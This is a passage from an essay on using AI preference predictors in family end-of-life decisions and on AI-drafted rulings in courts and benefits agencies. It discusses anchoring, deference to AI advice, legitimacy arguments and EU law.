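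The conditions still affect how relatives should treat a prediction. If the daughter dismisses a well-supported prediction because she has already made up her mind, she may no longer be honestly trying to do what her mother would want, but she is doing her job if she considers it and disagrees because of something her mother told her last year. A lawmaker starting from scratch could give relatives less authority, as England does, but would then have to decide whether the gain in accuracy is worth what patients and families lose.

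A program could also help settle the siblings' dispute without any new law. Suppose the rule requires them all to agree, and after another week they still can't. They then agree to ask a program and follow its answer. It predicts that their mother would refuse to go on. The elder son now has a good reason to accept the result, because he agreed to be bound by it. He would have had the same reason if they had agreed to toss a coin, but they had no right to gamble with their mother's life. They are entitled to use the program because it is accurate.

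## What happens to family deliberation when a prediction is introduced

Three siblings who agree to be bound by a program after weeks of argument know what they are giving up. A prediction would usually reach a family earlier and less formally. Ms. P's doctor might open the first family meeting by mentioning that a program estimates a 73% chance that she would refuse long-term ventilation, then add that this is only information and the decision is theirs. The prediction is advisory, so nobody has lost any authority. But the daughter, who wants to stop, now has a figure that supports her view. The younger son feels less unsure than he did before the meeting, and the elder son has to begin by explaining why the program is wrong.

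### How advice can settle the matter

People's later judgments tend to be pulled towards the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Without the prediction, the children might have started by recalling how their mother hated being helpless after her hip operation, and how much she would put up with to be at a family occasion. With it, they are likely to start from 73% and discuss whether to move away from it. They may reach the same decision either way, but they may never mention memories that have no obvious bearing on the number.

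Anchoring also makes a family's agreement with the program less informative, so doctors should trust it less. In the earlier example, the family is right in 70% of cases and the program in 82%, with independent errors. When they separately reach the same answer, it is right about 91% of the time. If families instead see the prediction first and adopt it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, they agree with the program more often, but the shared answer is right only 86% of the time.

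The families in this example improve from 70% to 76% accuracy only because the program is much more accurate than they are. If the program were 70.6% accurate, like Starke's models, the same amount of deference would leave families at about 70.3%. They would give up much of their own thinking to gain about 0.3 percentage points.

The bioethicist Rahimzadeh raised a related worry in 2024. As Earp and colleagues report it, surrogates may struggle to argue for their own view against a contrary prediction because they feel they have a greater burden of proof. Much of what the elder son knows about his mother is forty years of impressions he can't date or quote, while his sister can cite a percentage. If neither persuades the other, the family is likely to follow the prediction.

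Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think a prediction would be hard to resist partly because it looks like an "answer" to people struggling with a morally and emotionally complex choice. In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues conceded that people might give a P4 undue weight, since language models write as confidently when they have little evidence as when they have a lot. They suggested that developers have the program calculate and display its uncertainty.

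The law may add to the pressure. When substituted judgment is available, courts have preferred it to best interests, and Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that clinicians will therefore feel bound by the prediction. Suppose nobody knows whether Ms. P would have wanted dialysis, and her children and doctors all think it would only prolong her suffering. Today they can decline it in her best interests. But a program always gives an estimate, and if it gives a 58% chance that she would accept dialysis, a cautious hospital lawyer might say that her wishes are no longer unknown. Her family and doctors would then find it harder to ask what is good for her.

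Rid and Wendler's rule would prevent this, since they would use a PPP only when the patient's clinical interests are also unclear. A hospital could also treat predictions close to 50% as no evidence of her wishes. Either safeguard works only if doctors apply it before seeing the prediction, because the number is hard to disregard afterwards.

### Optional use and the duty to give reasons

Earp and colleagues reply to these worries in their 2026 article, and some of them reply at greater length in a 2025 book chapter, *Digital Psychological Twins in Medicine*. They want use of the P4 to be voluntary, so relatives who don't want to argue against a prediction can choose not to consider it. But if the patient is known to have wanted a P4, the presumption should be to use it.

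Refusing to look at the prediction can also cause problems. If the daughter looks and her brothers don't, she will argue with the number in mind even if she never mentions it. If all three refuse, a doctor may suspect they are hiding something, and the younger son may later regret not having looked. Making the prediction optional protects a family best if doctors offer it before anyone has run the program and don't ask relatives to justify declining it.

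Earp and colleagues also point out that families already have to give reasons. Conflicts between clinicians and relatives are common, and people expect both sides to support their views with reasonable evidence. This is a good reply to the view that relatives should never have to explain themselves. But a burden of proof also determines who loses when the reasons are inconclusive. At present, the outcome in those cases depends on the law or on how the siblings settle it among themselves. If they treat the prediction as correct until someone refutes it, the prediction will determine the outcome whenever nobody has a conclusive argument.

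Doctors could influence the family's discussion by how they present the prediction. They could ask all three children "Does that sound like her?" and invite their reasons, instead of asking only the elder son why he disagrees. Earp and colleagues want families to receive counselling on how the program works and to hear that its output is one more source of evidence.

Earp and colleagues also see a benefit in disagreement. A daughter who rejects a prediction will have to say why, and may realise that her own emotional needs, money worries or values are influencing her. They admit that this could be stressful and want researchers to test it. A surrogate whom Howard and colleagues interviewed described a similar but gentler benefit. The surrogate thought that people don't at first understand what they are being asked to decide, and that a predictor could help by making their role clear.

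Using disagreement to expose motives lets relatives who agree with the program escape scrutiny. A son who wants to stop treatment so that he can inherit would have nothing to explain if the program predicted that the patient would refuse it. In the earlier example, relatives acting for themselves disagreed with the program in 60% of cases, so the other 40% would attract no attention. It would be fairer to ask everyone for reasons before anyone knows the prediction.

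Earp and colleagues also give the example of an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and must suddenly decide for him. They think a P4 could help her accept the reversal of roles. It might, but if it writes the way her father did, she may go on obeying him.

The 2025 chapter also responds to Riddle, who argued that a P4 would be useful only if it largely removed clinicians from the decision. The chapter calls this a false dichotomy, because a P4 might still be worthwhile even if keeping people involved sacrificed some of the benefits of automation. The same could be true if relatives stayed involved, but how much they would still deliberate depends on how people treat advice they are free to ignore.

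### A trial in which relatives overrode the computer

The most relevant evidence from actual patient care suggests that relatives can be very hard to influence. In January 2019, *Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* reported a trial of such an aid for families of ventilated patients. The trial involved 277 patients, 416 surrogates and 427 clinicians.

Rosielle (2019), in *Decision-Making in the ICU*, explains that the aid estimated the patient's prognosis and used relatives' answers about the patient's values to recommend a goal of care, such as prolonging life at any cost or maximising comfort. Relatives could change the recommended goal. The doctors received the output before a family meeting and were encouraged to use it there.

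The researchers mainly tested whether the aid would bring relatives' estimates of survival closer to the clinicians', and it did not. Rosielle, a palliative care doctor who examined the supplementary data, reports that doctors put the chance of surviving a year at about 49% on average. Relatives who had used the aid thought the doctors' figure was about 58%, while those who had not used it thought it was about 67%. The aid therefore gave relatives a better idea of what the doctors believed, but relatives in both groups put the patient's chance at around 70%.

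Relatives often rejected the recommended goal as well. In the group that used the aid, 82 surrogates (43%) favoured more aggressive treatment than their own account of the patient's preferences supported. According to Rosielle, almost everyone who changed the goal made it more aggressive. The aid slightly reduced relatives' uncertainty about the decision but did not change their distress or what happened to the patients.

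Rosielle concludes that many relatives are unwilling to act on what they know of the patient's values, but some of them may have been correcting a crude summary. If Ms. P's daughter ticks a box saying her mother valued comfort, and the program recommends comfort care, the daughter can reasonably reply that her mother would have put up with a month of discomfort for a fair chance of going home. The trial can't distinguish relatives who overrode the patient's wishes from relatives who understood those wishes in more detail than a questionnaire could record.

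Some relatives may also distrust a hospital's reasons for using the software. In Relias Media's *Unexpected Findings on Web-Based Tool for ICU Surrogates*, lead researcher Christopher Cox called the results humbling because people had promoted decision aids as a way to reduce the costs of care. The surrogates who told Howard and colleagues that a predictor might be used to deny expensive treatment feared this sort of motive.

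### Predicting survival and predicting a choice

Relatives have different reasons for rejecting a survival estimate than for rejecting a preference prediction, so the trial doesn't show that Ms. P's children would dismiss a preference prediction too. A daughter who hears that her mother has a 50% chance of survival can accept the figure for patients in general and still believe that her mother will survive. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, an online randomized trial with relatives of people with chronic lung disease, about three quarters of participants were more optimistic than they thought the doctor was, whether or not the doctor answered their question directly.

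A survival estimate leaves open what to do. Two children can agree that their mother has a 50% chance of surviving and disagree about whether she would want to take that chance. A preference prediction addresses what she would want, which is the question they are supposed to answer under substituted judgment. They may feel that rejecting it means going against their mother, whereas rejecting a survival estimate is just being hopeful, so the preference prediction could be much harder to ignore.

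On the other hand, relatives have better grounds for challenging a preference prediction than a survival prediction. Ms. P's children know her well, though they know little about sepsis. They may therefore find a program that predicts her wishes intrusive, especially if they are already confident about what she would want. Relatives can also come to trust a survival model over time, because doctors can compare its predictions with the number of patients who die. In the decision-aid trial, the model predicted that about half would survive a year, and 40% had died by six months. Doctors cannot check a preference predictor this way, because they cannot find out whether patients who died would have agreed with it.

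Whether the prediction is for or against treatment probably matters too. When relatives in the trial departed from the recommendation, they mostly chose more treatment, and the Swiss relatives in Frey's study also leaned towards treatment when in doubt. If Ms. P's children have the same tendency, they might argue for hours about a prediction that she would refuse treatment but accept without question a prediction that she would continue it. A hospital that worried only about relatives who resist predictions would overlook those who accept them too readily.

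### When people follow AI advice

Doctors can defer to a computer even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was an AI's suggestion. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

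In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who saw an AI's estimate moved their own about halfway towards it. Someone who first said 30% and then saw 50% would typically settle near 40%. The effect was stronger under time pressure.

Doctors don't always defer to AI, though. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which physicians who received a chatbot's assessments wrote clinical notes that were almost impossible to tell apart from those of physicians who didn't. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) cites a trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The model did better on its own than the physicians did, so they presumably ignored some good advice.

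Choosing for a parent is a moral question as well as a factual one. According to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. Yet AI advice can change moral judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgments about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it gave no reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that recommendations with reasons influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while recommendations without reasons had less influence.

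If reasons make AI advice more persuasive, a P4 that cites an old e-mail may sway a family more than a PPP that returns only a percentage. That is welcome if the e-mail is genuine and relevant. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If the e-mail supports stopping treatment, the daughter who already wants to stop is the least likely to ask when her mother wrote it, or whether she wrote it at all.

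Whether people adopt a prediction also depends on how confident they are in their own view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which people working on puzzles had given a different answer from the AI. The odds that they would switch to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. If someone with a confidence of 2 had a 60% chance of switching, someone with a confidence of 4 would have about a 34% chance. The study had only 27 participants, but the pattern is plausible. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) likewise cites a finding that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

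None of these people were deciding whether their own mother should live, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to families. If the pattern does carry over, predictions will most influence relatives who have no firm view. They are the relatives a predictor is most likely to relieve, and the least able to notice when it is wrong. In a divided family, changing one person's mind may be enough. If the daughter wants to stop treatment and the elder son doesn't, a prediction that persuades the younger son would settle a vote.

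Relatives may not be able to tell researchers how much a prediction influenced them, since *Annie, Are You Okay?* also notes that people's opinions of an AI adviser often don't match how much they rely on it. Researchers could instead use a method from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which counts separately how often people switch to a correct AI answer and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. In a healthy deliberation, relatives would often do both. Researchers could measure this with hypothetical scenarios that the patient has already answered.

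### Before or after the family talks

If the doctor waits to share the prediction until the children have talked, they can start by talking about their mother and form a view that doesn't depend on the program. If the prediction then matches their view, the agreement is more reassuring. If it doesn't, they have a good reason to take another evening to decide.

But talking first could also make a family stubborn. According to I.M. Matters' *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals* (2019), an editorial published with the decision-aid trial called the value of deliberation in clinical decisions "unsubstantiated" and argued that making people deliberate often leads to worse decisions and may mainly increase their confidence. This is too sweeping for families, since the families in Frey's study were no less accurate after their discussions, though they were hardly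 more accurate either. If two evenings of talk leave Ms. P's children much surer but only slightly better informed, they may dismiss a prediction worth considering.

A good compromise would be for each relative to write down their view and their reasons before the family talks. Howard and colleagues did something similar in their group interviews, where participants gave written ratings before hearing what the others thought. The family would then talk, see the prediction and talk again. The younger son could reread what he wrote and ask whether he has since learned something about his mother or has only seen the prediction.

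Showing the program's confidence might help in the second conversation. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of house prices in which this helped people judge when to trust a model. It also cites a diabetes study in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

All of this takes time, and doctors may need a decision quickly for patients with severe acute brain injury, the case discussed in *Patient preference predictors revisited*. They might then have to show the prediction at the start, under the kind of time pressure that made pathologists rely more on the AI.

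### Showing the prediction only to clinicians

Tretter and Samhammer (2023), in *For the sake of multifacetedness*, say that relatives should not see the prediction at all. They are responding to Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno, who would give both clinicians and relatives access. Tretter and Samhammer argue that people have many sides, while data tend to present one clear picture and AI systems handle ambiguity poorly. The relatives' role is to supply what the data leave out, but if they see the prediction, they may lose confidence in their own judgment and conform to it.

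Ms. P might have been brisk and unsentimental in her e-mails but quite different with her grandchildren. If her daughter reads that the program expects a refusal, she may remember mainly the brisk side, whereas she is more likely to describe both sides if she hasn't seen the prediction. This is a good reason to protect relatives' independence, even if they are no more accurate than the program.

It is a weaker argument for keeping the prediction from the family. The doctor who runs the meeting will have seen the prediction and may be anchored herself, as the radiologists and pathologists were. She may ask leading questions or give more time to the child who agrees with the program. The elder son would then be arguing against a number he has never seen and can't challenge. If the children have the legal authority to decide, the hospital would also be withholding evidence from them.

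Most patients in the Washington survey didn't want this either, since they wanted their family to see the prediction. A hospital could get most of the benefit that Tretter and Samhammer want by delaying disclosure. Someone who takes no part in the meeting could withhold the prediction from both doctors and relatives until everyone has given an independent view.

### Defaults and tie-breakers

Hospitals already have defaults, so the soft default that Howard and colleagues suggest may be a smaller step beyond advice than it sounds. Doctors normally try to restart a patient's heart unless someone has decided otherwise, and a ventilator stays on until someone asks to stop it. A default based on the patient's likely wishes could be better than one set without regard to them.

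A prediction could also spare relatives from having to state the decision themselves. Mr. F, who had never discussed ventilation with his wife, might find it easier not to object to a proposal than to tell a doctor to stop. But his silence could mean that he agrees, that he is exhausted, or that he didn't understand he could refuse, so doctors would need to ask him directly.

When several relatives share authority, the chance that they cancel the default depends on how many of them must object. Suppose each of Ms. P's three children independently has a 30% chance of objecting. If one objection is enough, the family will cancel the default 66% of the time. If a majority must object, this falls to 22%, and if all three must object, to 3%. Letting a single child reopen the discussion protects deliberation best, since the objection then leads only to more discussion and doesn't decide the treatment.

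A hospital could instead use the program only when a family is deadlocked. Most families would then deliberate as they do now. In the case of S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state, a prediction would give her husband and parents an estimate of her choice that came from neither side. But families probably deadlock most often over patients whose choices are hard to predict, so the program may be less accurate as a tie-breaker than it is on average.

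Knowing that a tie-breaker is available can also change how the siblings argue before they use it. If the daughter expects the program to predict refusal, because most people would refuse, she has less reason to give her brother the extra ten days he wants. Doctors could reduce this problem by offering the program only after the siblings have seriously tried to agree, and by asking them to decide beforehand whether its prediction will be binding.

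### Letting the patient correct the prediction

The proposals so far introduce the prediction when the patient can no longer object to it. Ballantyne and Style suggested in 2024 that a P4 could instead draft an advance directive while the person still has capacity. As Earp and colleagues describe it, the person would approve or edit the draft, involving her family if she wanted. Milian and Bhattacharyya later proposed a similar P4-assisted living will.

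This design turns the prediction into a draft for the patient to correct. Ms. P might read that the program predicts she would refuse dialysis, and cross it out. Once she has approved the rest, the draft states her own decisions, which have an authority that a prediction lacks. She could also ask her children whether the draft sounds like her, which would make her part of the family's deliberation.

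The draft may anchor the patient. Howard and colleagues cite research showing that the default options in advance directives influence the goals people set for the end of their lives. Someone who scrolls through a finished document and presses "approve" has not thought as hard as someone who filled in a blank form. Funer and Hempeler argue in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice* that a deliberate expression of will respects autonomy more robustly than even a highly accurate prediction, and they want more investment in digital tools that help people plan. By that standard, the program should ask Ms. P a few hard questions before it shows her a draft.

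Even a carefully edited directive may have little effect on treatment. Earp and colleagues cite a review by Morrison and others that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. A program could help people who would otherwise never write a directive, but doctors would still have to find the document and apply it to a situation the patient may not have foreseen.

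People could also train the program themselves. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) held four workshops in which 15 people aged 40 and over each trained a language model, ACPAgent, to act as their proxy. The participants worked through five scenarios about resuscitation, ranging from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagree. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions, but they had only just told it what they valued.

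Participants imagined that such an agent could help them put their values into words, teach them about the decisions ahead, defend their wishes in a family conflict, or make decisions for a human to approve. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to act for them, which may partly explain the appeal. Sim and colleagues think the most promising role is an advocate that learns a person's preferences over the years and represents those preferences when others plan the person's care.

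The participants trained the agent individually and then discussed it with each other, not with their families. A family version would be worth testing. If the agent got a scenario wrong, Ms. P's children would hear her explain why. But she might say what she thought they wanted to hear. Earp and colleagues note that people who plan their care in front of others can feel pressure to stress family or religious values and play down their wish for personal freedom. She could avoid some of this pressure by training the agent alone and going over the results with her children afterwards.

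In that conversation, she could also tell them what to do if they ever disagree with the program. She might tell them to trust themselves, and then the elder son would not have to prove that the program was wrong about her. But if she told them to trust the program, his sister could hold him to that.

### What each use preserves

The table shows what is likely to happen to four values under each degree of delegation. "Evidence" means studies bear fairly directly on the entry, "argument" means the entry rests mainly on reasoning, and "neither" means plausible arguments point both ways and no study has settled the matter. The evidence on entrustment comes from surveys of what patients want, because researchers have not yet followed families who received a prediction.

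| Value | Advisory use | Default use | Decisive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrustment | Preserved; most surveyed patients want their family to decide (evidence) | Partly preserved; 18% of patients in the Washington survey chose this (evidence) | Lost, except for the 7% who chose it (evidence) |
| Solidarity | Preserved if relatives still discuss the patient and not just the prediction (argument) | Preserved if an objection can change the treatment (argument) | Relatives can comfort each other but have no part in the decision (argument) |
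| Acceptance | May rise or fall, depending on whether the prediction matches the family's view (neither) | May relieve undecided relatives or leave silent ones with doubts (neither) | Probably harder for relatives who disagree, because nobody had to listen to them (argument) |
| Legitimacy | Preserved, because the people with legal authority still decide and can answer for it (argument) | Preserved if relatives can object without having to prove the program wrong (argument) | Requires the patient's own instruction or a new law (argument) |

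## Courts, public agencies and ethics committees

Suppose a cook in Nevada applies for unemployment benefits. Her employer says she quit, which could disqualify her, but she says he cut her hours until she couldn't pay her rent. A referee hears both and rules. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes the state's plan to have AI draft such rulings from the hearing transcript and documents, with a recommendation to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the decision. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

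Under the plan, a referee who agrees with the program just signs, but if the referee disagrees, the agency investigates the discrepancy. A referee with a few minutes per case will mostly sign, so the program's recommendation, though formally advisory, may work more like a default in practice.

Applying the equal-accuracy test means imagining that the agency drops both the hearing and the referee. The program reads only the documents and denies the claim, which the referee would also have denied after listening to the cook for an hour.

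### What carries over from the family

The cook has a stronger claim to a say than Ms. P's children do, because the decision is about the cook's own rent and she can speak for herself.

The cook also has a stronger claim to reasons than Ms. P's children do, because the referee is using the state's power over her, while the children give each other reasons as equals. If the ruling says she should have complained about her hours before leaving, she knows what to contest on appeal. Answerability matters here too, because somebody has to justify that use of power and be able to reconsider it.

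The family's intimacy with the patient has no counterpart here, since a referee who had worked beside the cook for ten years would have to step aside. Critics called preference predictors "stochastic strangers", but the law calls for a stranger in this role. The cook also didn't entrust the decision to this referee, whom the agency assigned. Private arbitration is an exception, because the parties choose their arbitrator and might prefer a program.

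The case for a human referee is therefore that a person can hear those involved, give reasons and answer for the decision. A program might be able to do at least some of this, but it could never have the relationship with Ms. P that her daughter has.

### Good results from a process nobody can follow

The philosopher Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argued that algorithmic decisions can lack legitimacy even when their results are good. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He adapts Estlund's worry about rule by those who know best, and his argument is short:

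1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. That reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. He says that if only results mattered, cruelty to witnesses could be justified whenever it made verdicts more accurate, and that if only procedure mattered, a respectful process that reliably did harm would be acceptable.

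He considers a program that picks out likely tax evaders, and thinks taxpayers need to know more than what it does. If the state is to treat them as equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors the program uses, though they needn't follow every line of code. Secrecy laws often prevent this. Machine learning also produces rules that no programmer wrote, and agencies build new programs on top of old ones until hardly anybody understands the whole system.

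Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle these systems, which may catch more evaders and, if carefully designed, might be less biased than officials. He looks for ways to keep people involved, such as human review, but doubts that any single measure is enough.

The second premise is weaker. A benefits agency could use a points system that the cook can check by hand. A language model can write her a clear page of reasons, but those reasons may not have produced the result. The same doubt applies to a referee who decides in the first minute and finds his reasons afterwards.

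*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) makes a different objection to the argument. It holds that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads officials to violate duties they owe the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. If so, critics would need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate. But an agency that uses an algorithm still has duties of its own. If it owes the cook an explanation and buys a program that makes one impossible, it has wronged her. Danaher's argument therefore works best as a complaint about institutions that choose tools they can't explain.

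### A human decision or a better one

The legal scholar Aziz Huq asked in 2020 whether people should have a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examined the possible justifications and found none of them adequate. He would rather give people a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. For machines, this means a right to a well-calibrated decision, which requires, among other things, that the risks a program predicts match what happens. Huq also thinks the discretion of human judges has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects".

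His challenge is serious when the program is more accurate than the referees. Suppose referees are wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and the program in 12. An agency that insists on referees gets eight more cases wrong per hundred, and some of the people affected will miss their rent. Anyone who defends the referees has to say what those people get in return.

However, the holder of a right can waive it. The agency can ask the cook whether she would accept a less accurate decision from a referee, whereas nobody could ask Ms. P whether she would accept one from her children. If the cook prefers the referee after hearing both error rates, she mostly bears the risk herself. This answers Huq fairly well for benefits claims, but less well for lawsuits, where the other side may want the more accurate program, or for bail hearings, where a mistake can lead to a stranger being hurt.

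### Objections that survive a correct answer

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that judges, doctors and citizens have duties toward particular people that they can't hand over to AI, even when the program is right. In her view, someone who is sent to prison for life or refused cover for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for them. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and regards it as part of respecting a person's dignity. She adds that those who hand over such decisions also degrade themselves, because they stop exercising their own moral capacities.

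This argument is persuasive for life sentences. But a judge who decides sixty bail cases in a morning bears very little of the moral weight of each one, so the argument also counts against many human decisions. It also matters less when the stakes are lower. Susienka limits her claim to some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones.

Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, argues that English courts should not enforce an AI's ruling in a construction dispute, even if both companies agreed to it and the AI is more accurate than human adjudicators. In his view, a ruling deserves the state's backing only if it has a human author who can take responsibility for it and courts can supervise the process. He does not make giving reasons a minimum condition, because English law already lets parties agree to an award without them.

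Meliniotis accepts that decision-makers are rarely liable for their mistakes, which could make this responsibility seem largely symbolic, but he thinks that signing an award still commits a person to answering for it. He also points out that parties can challenge an adjudicator with a conflict of interest, and that human biases differ from one adjudicator to the next, whereas a single program would repeat the same bias everywhere.

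Equal accuracy at the first hearing doesn't guarantee equal accuracy after an appeal. Suppose referees and the program are each wrong in 15% of cases. If a referee wrongly turns the cook down, a second referee who hears the case afresh, and whose errors are independent of the first's, has an 85% chance of getting it right. If the same program reads the same file again, it will probably repeat its mistake. The referees' advantage is smaller in practice because they make some of the same mistakes. An agency could also use a different program or a human for appeals.

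Judges and officials who think for themselves can also limit a government's power. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on disagreement and resistance among its own officials. A governor who quietly wants to pay fewer benefits has to win over dozens of referees, some of whom will refuse, but might only need to change one threshold in a program. This is a good reason to keep human referees, though it has no real parallel in families. The test applied to the cook does not capture this reason at all, because her own claim fails either way.

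Another objection, from Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, is that an AI could predict how a good judge would decide and still lack the kind of rationale a valid judgment needs, because its prediction comes from correlations in legal texts. The prediction would then not count as a ruling, just as predicting the winning ticket doesn't replace the draw in the lottery example from the discussion of legitimacy. The objection is convincing where the law leaves a choice to the judge's discretion, but less so where the judge has to find a plain fact, such as whether the employer cut the cook's hours.

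### Robot judges in experiments

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how fair Americans think AI judges are. In their first experiment, 1,710 people read about John Smith, who lost one of three cases: he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

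Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and gave the algorithm 0.47 points less than the human. A hearing and a decision people could understand each raised ratings by about 0.3 points. The gap between algorithm and human didn't differ reliably between the camera case and the prison sentence case.

A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case and found a gap of 0.58 points. The table gives the average ratings implied by the researchers' estimates.

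| Procedure | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision nobody can easily follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision anyone can follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing helps both kinds of judge about equally, so giving everyone one leaves the gap between human and AI judges roughly the same. The gap narrows only when the AI judge offers something the human judge doesn't. An AI judge with a hearing scores 0.29 points below a human judge without one, and an AI decision people can understand scores 0.28 points below a human decision they can't. When the AI judge offered both and the human judge neither, there was no significant difference. That comparison is realistic for the many disputes that officials now settle on paper because hearings cost too much.

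The researchers varied whether people could follow the decision, meaning whether it was made with a flowchart that others could rerun to see how much each factor mattered. Calling this "explanation" would be misleading, because John didn't receive reasons addressed to him. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites another study in which clear, individual reasons did significantly narrow the gap between automated and human decisions.

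Chen and colleagues told participants that the human and the algorithm were both highly accurate at predicting risk, but they still thought the algorithm made more mistakes. The researchers estimate that this belief accounts for 29% of the gap, a belief that the algorithm was less thorough for 27%, the feeling that it understood John less well for 12%, and his lack of voice for 2%. The last figure is unsurprising, since the researchers gave John a hearing equally often with each kind of judge.

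Chen and colleagues estimate that about 0.42 points of the gap would have remained if participants had thought both judges equally accurate. This suggests a more modest conclusion than their inference that the gap could disappear as people come to see AI as accurate. The estimate depends on strong assumptions that, as the researchers say, nobody can verify, but it gives a rough answer to the equal-accuracy test, in favour of human judges.

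### Whether people only want mistakes corrected

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. They independently varied who made the decision, what rights applicants had, and the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

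Offering an appeal raised the chance that people chose a system by 16 percentage points, and this effect changed by less than 3 points across the range of error rates. If applicants valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, the effect should have grown with the error rate. An appeal that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would correct the rejections of 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest.

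Human involvement mattered more, at 27 points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had about the same effect, although the researchers warn against treating such comparisons as exchange rates. The stated error rate varied independently of human involvement, so the 27 points reflect a preference for human involvement at equal accuracy. This preference didn't grow with the error rate.

These results make it hard to believe that people care only about mistakes, but they don't prove that people value procedure for its own sake. Participants may have suspected that appeals would be useless in a system with many errors, or they may not have thought about the numbers at all. The choices were also hypothetical.

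Nobody in either study had lost a real case. England's Online Civil Money Claims service could provide a better test, because an algorithm already makes some of its decisions. Meliniotis explains that when a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, the algorithm sets the instalments, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider. The algorithm is thus used by default, with an easy way to object. Researchers could ask defendants whether they thought the process was fair, and then check which of them kept up the payments.

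### Feeling fairly treated

Even if a survey found that every debtor felt fairly treated, that wouldn't make the procedure legitimate, because it wouldn't show that the agency had the right to decide. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it.

People may also go along with a system they think is illegitimate because they need what it provides. In the hiring study, job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. They may have been willing to apply because they needed jobs. A court that counted how many people used its AI judge would also struggle to tell whether they accepted it or just needed a ruling.

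Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a cynical designer could exploit their findings by offering long hearings that never change the outcome, or soothing explanations that are untrue. Human judges can do the same and are very hard to catch, but a program should be easier to check. An auditor could rerun a thousand cases without the claimants' testimony and count how many decisions change. If none do, the hearings are a sham. If some do, the auditor would still have to check whether the testimony affected them for good reasons.

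### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The right has exceptions, for instance where a law authorises the decision or the person has explicitly consented. A person who has consented can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

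Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* objects that no guidance exists on which effects are significant or how to judge the quality of a human review. An agency might argue that Article 22 doesn't cover its decisions if a referee signs them after five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

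The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override them. Courts that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision.

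These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For systems used in justice, they now start on December 2, 2027.

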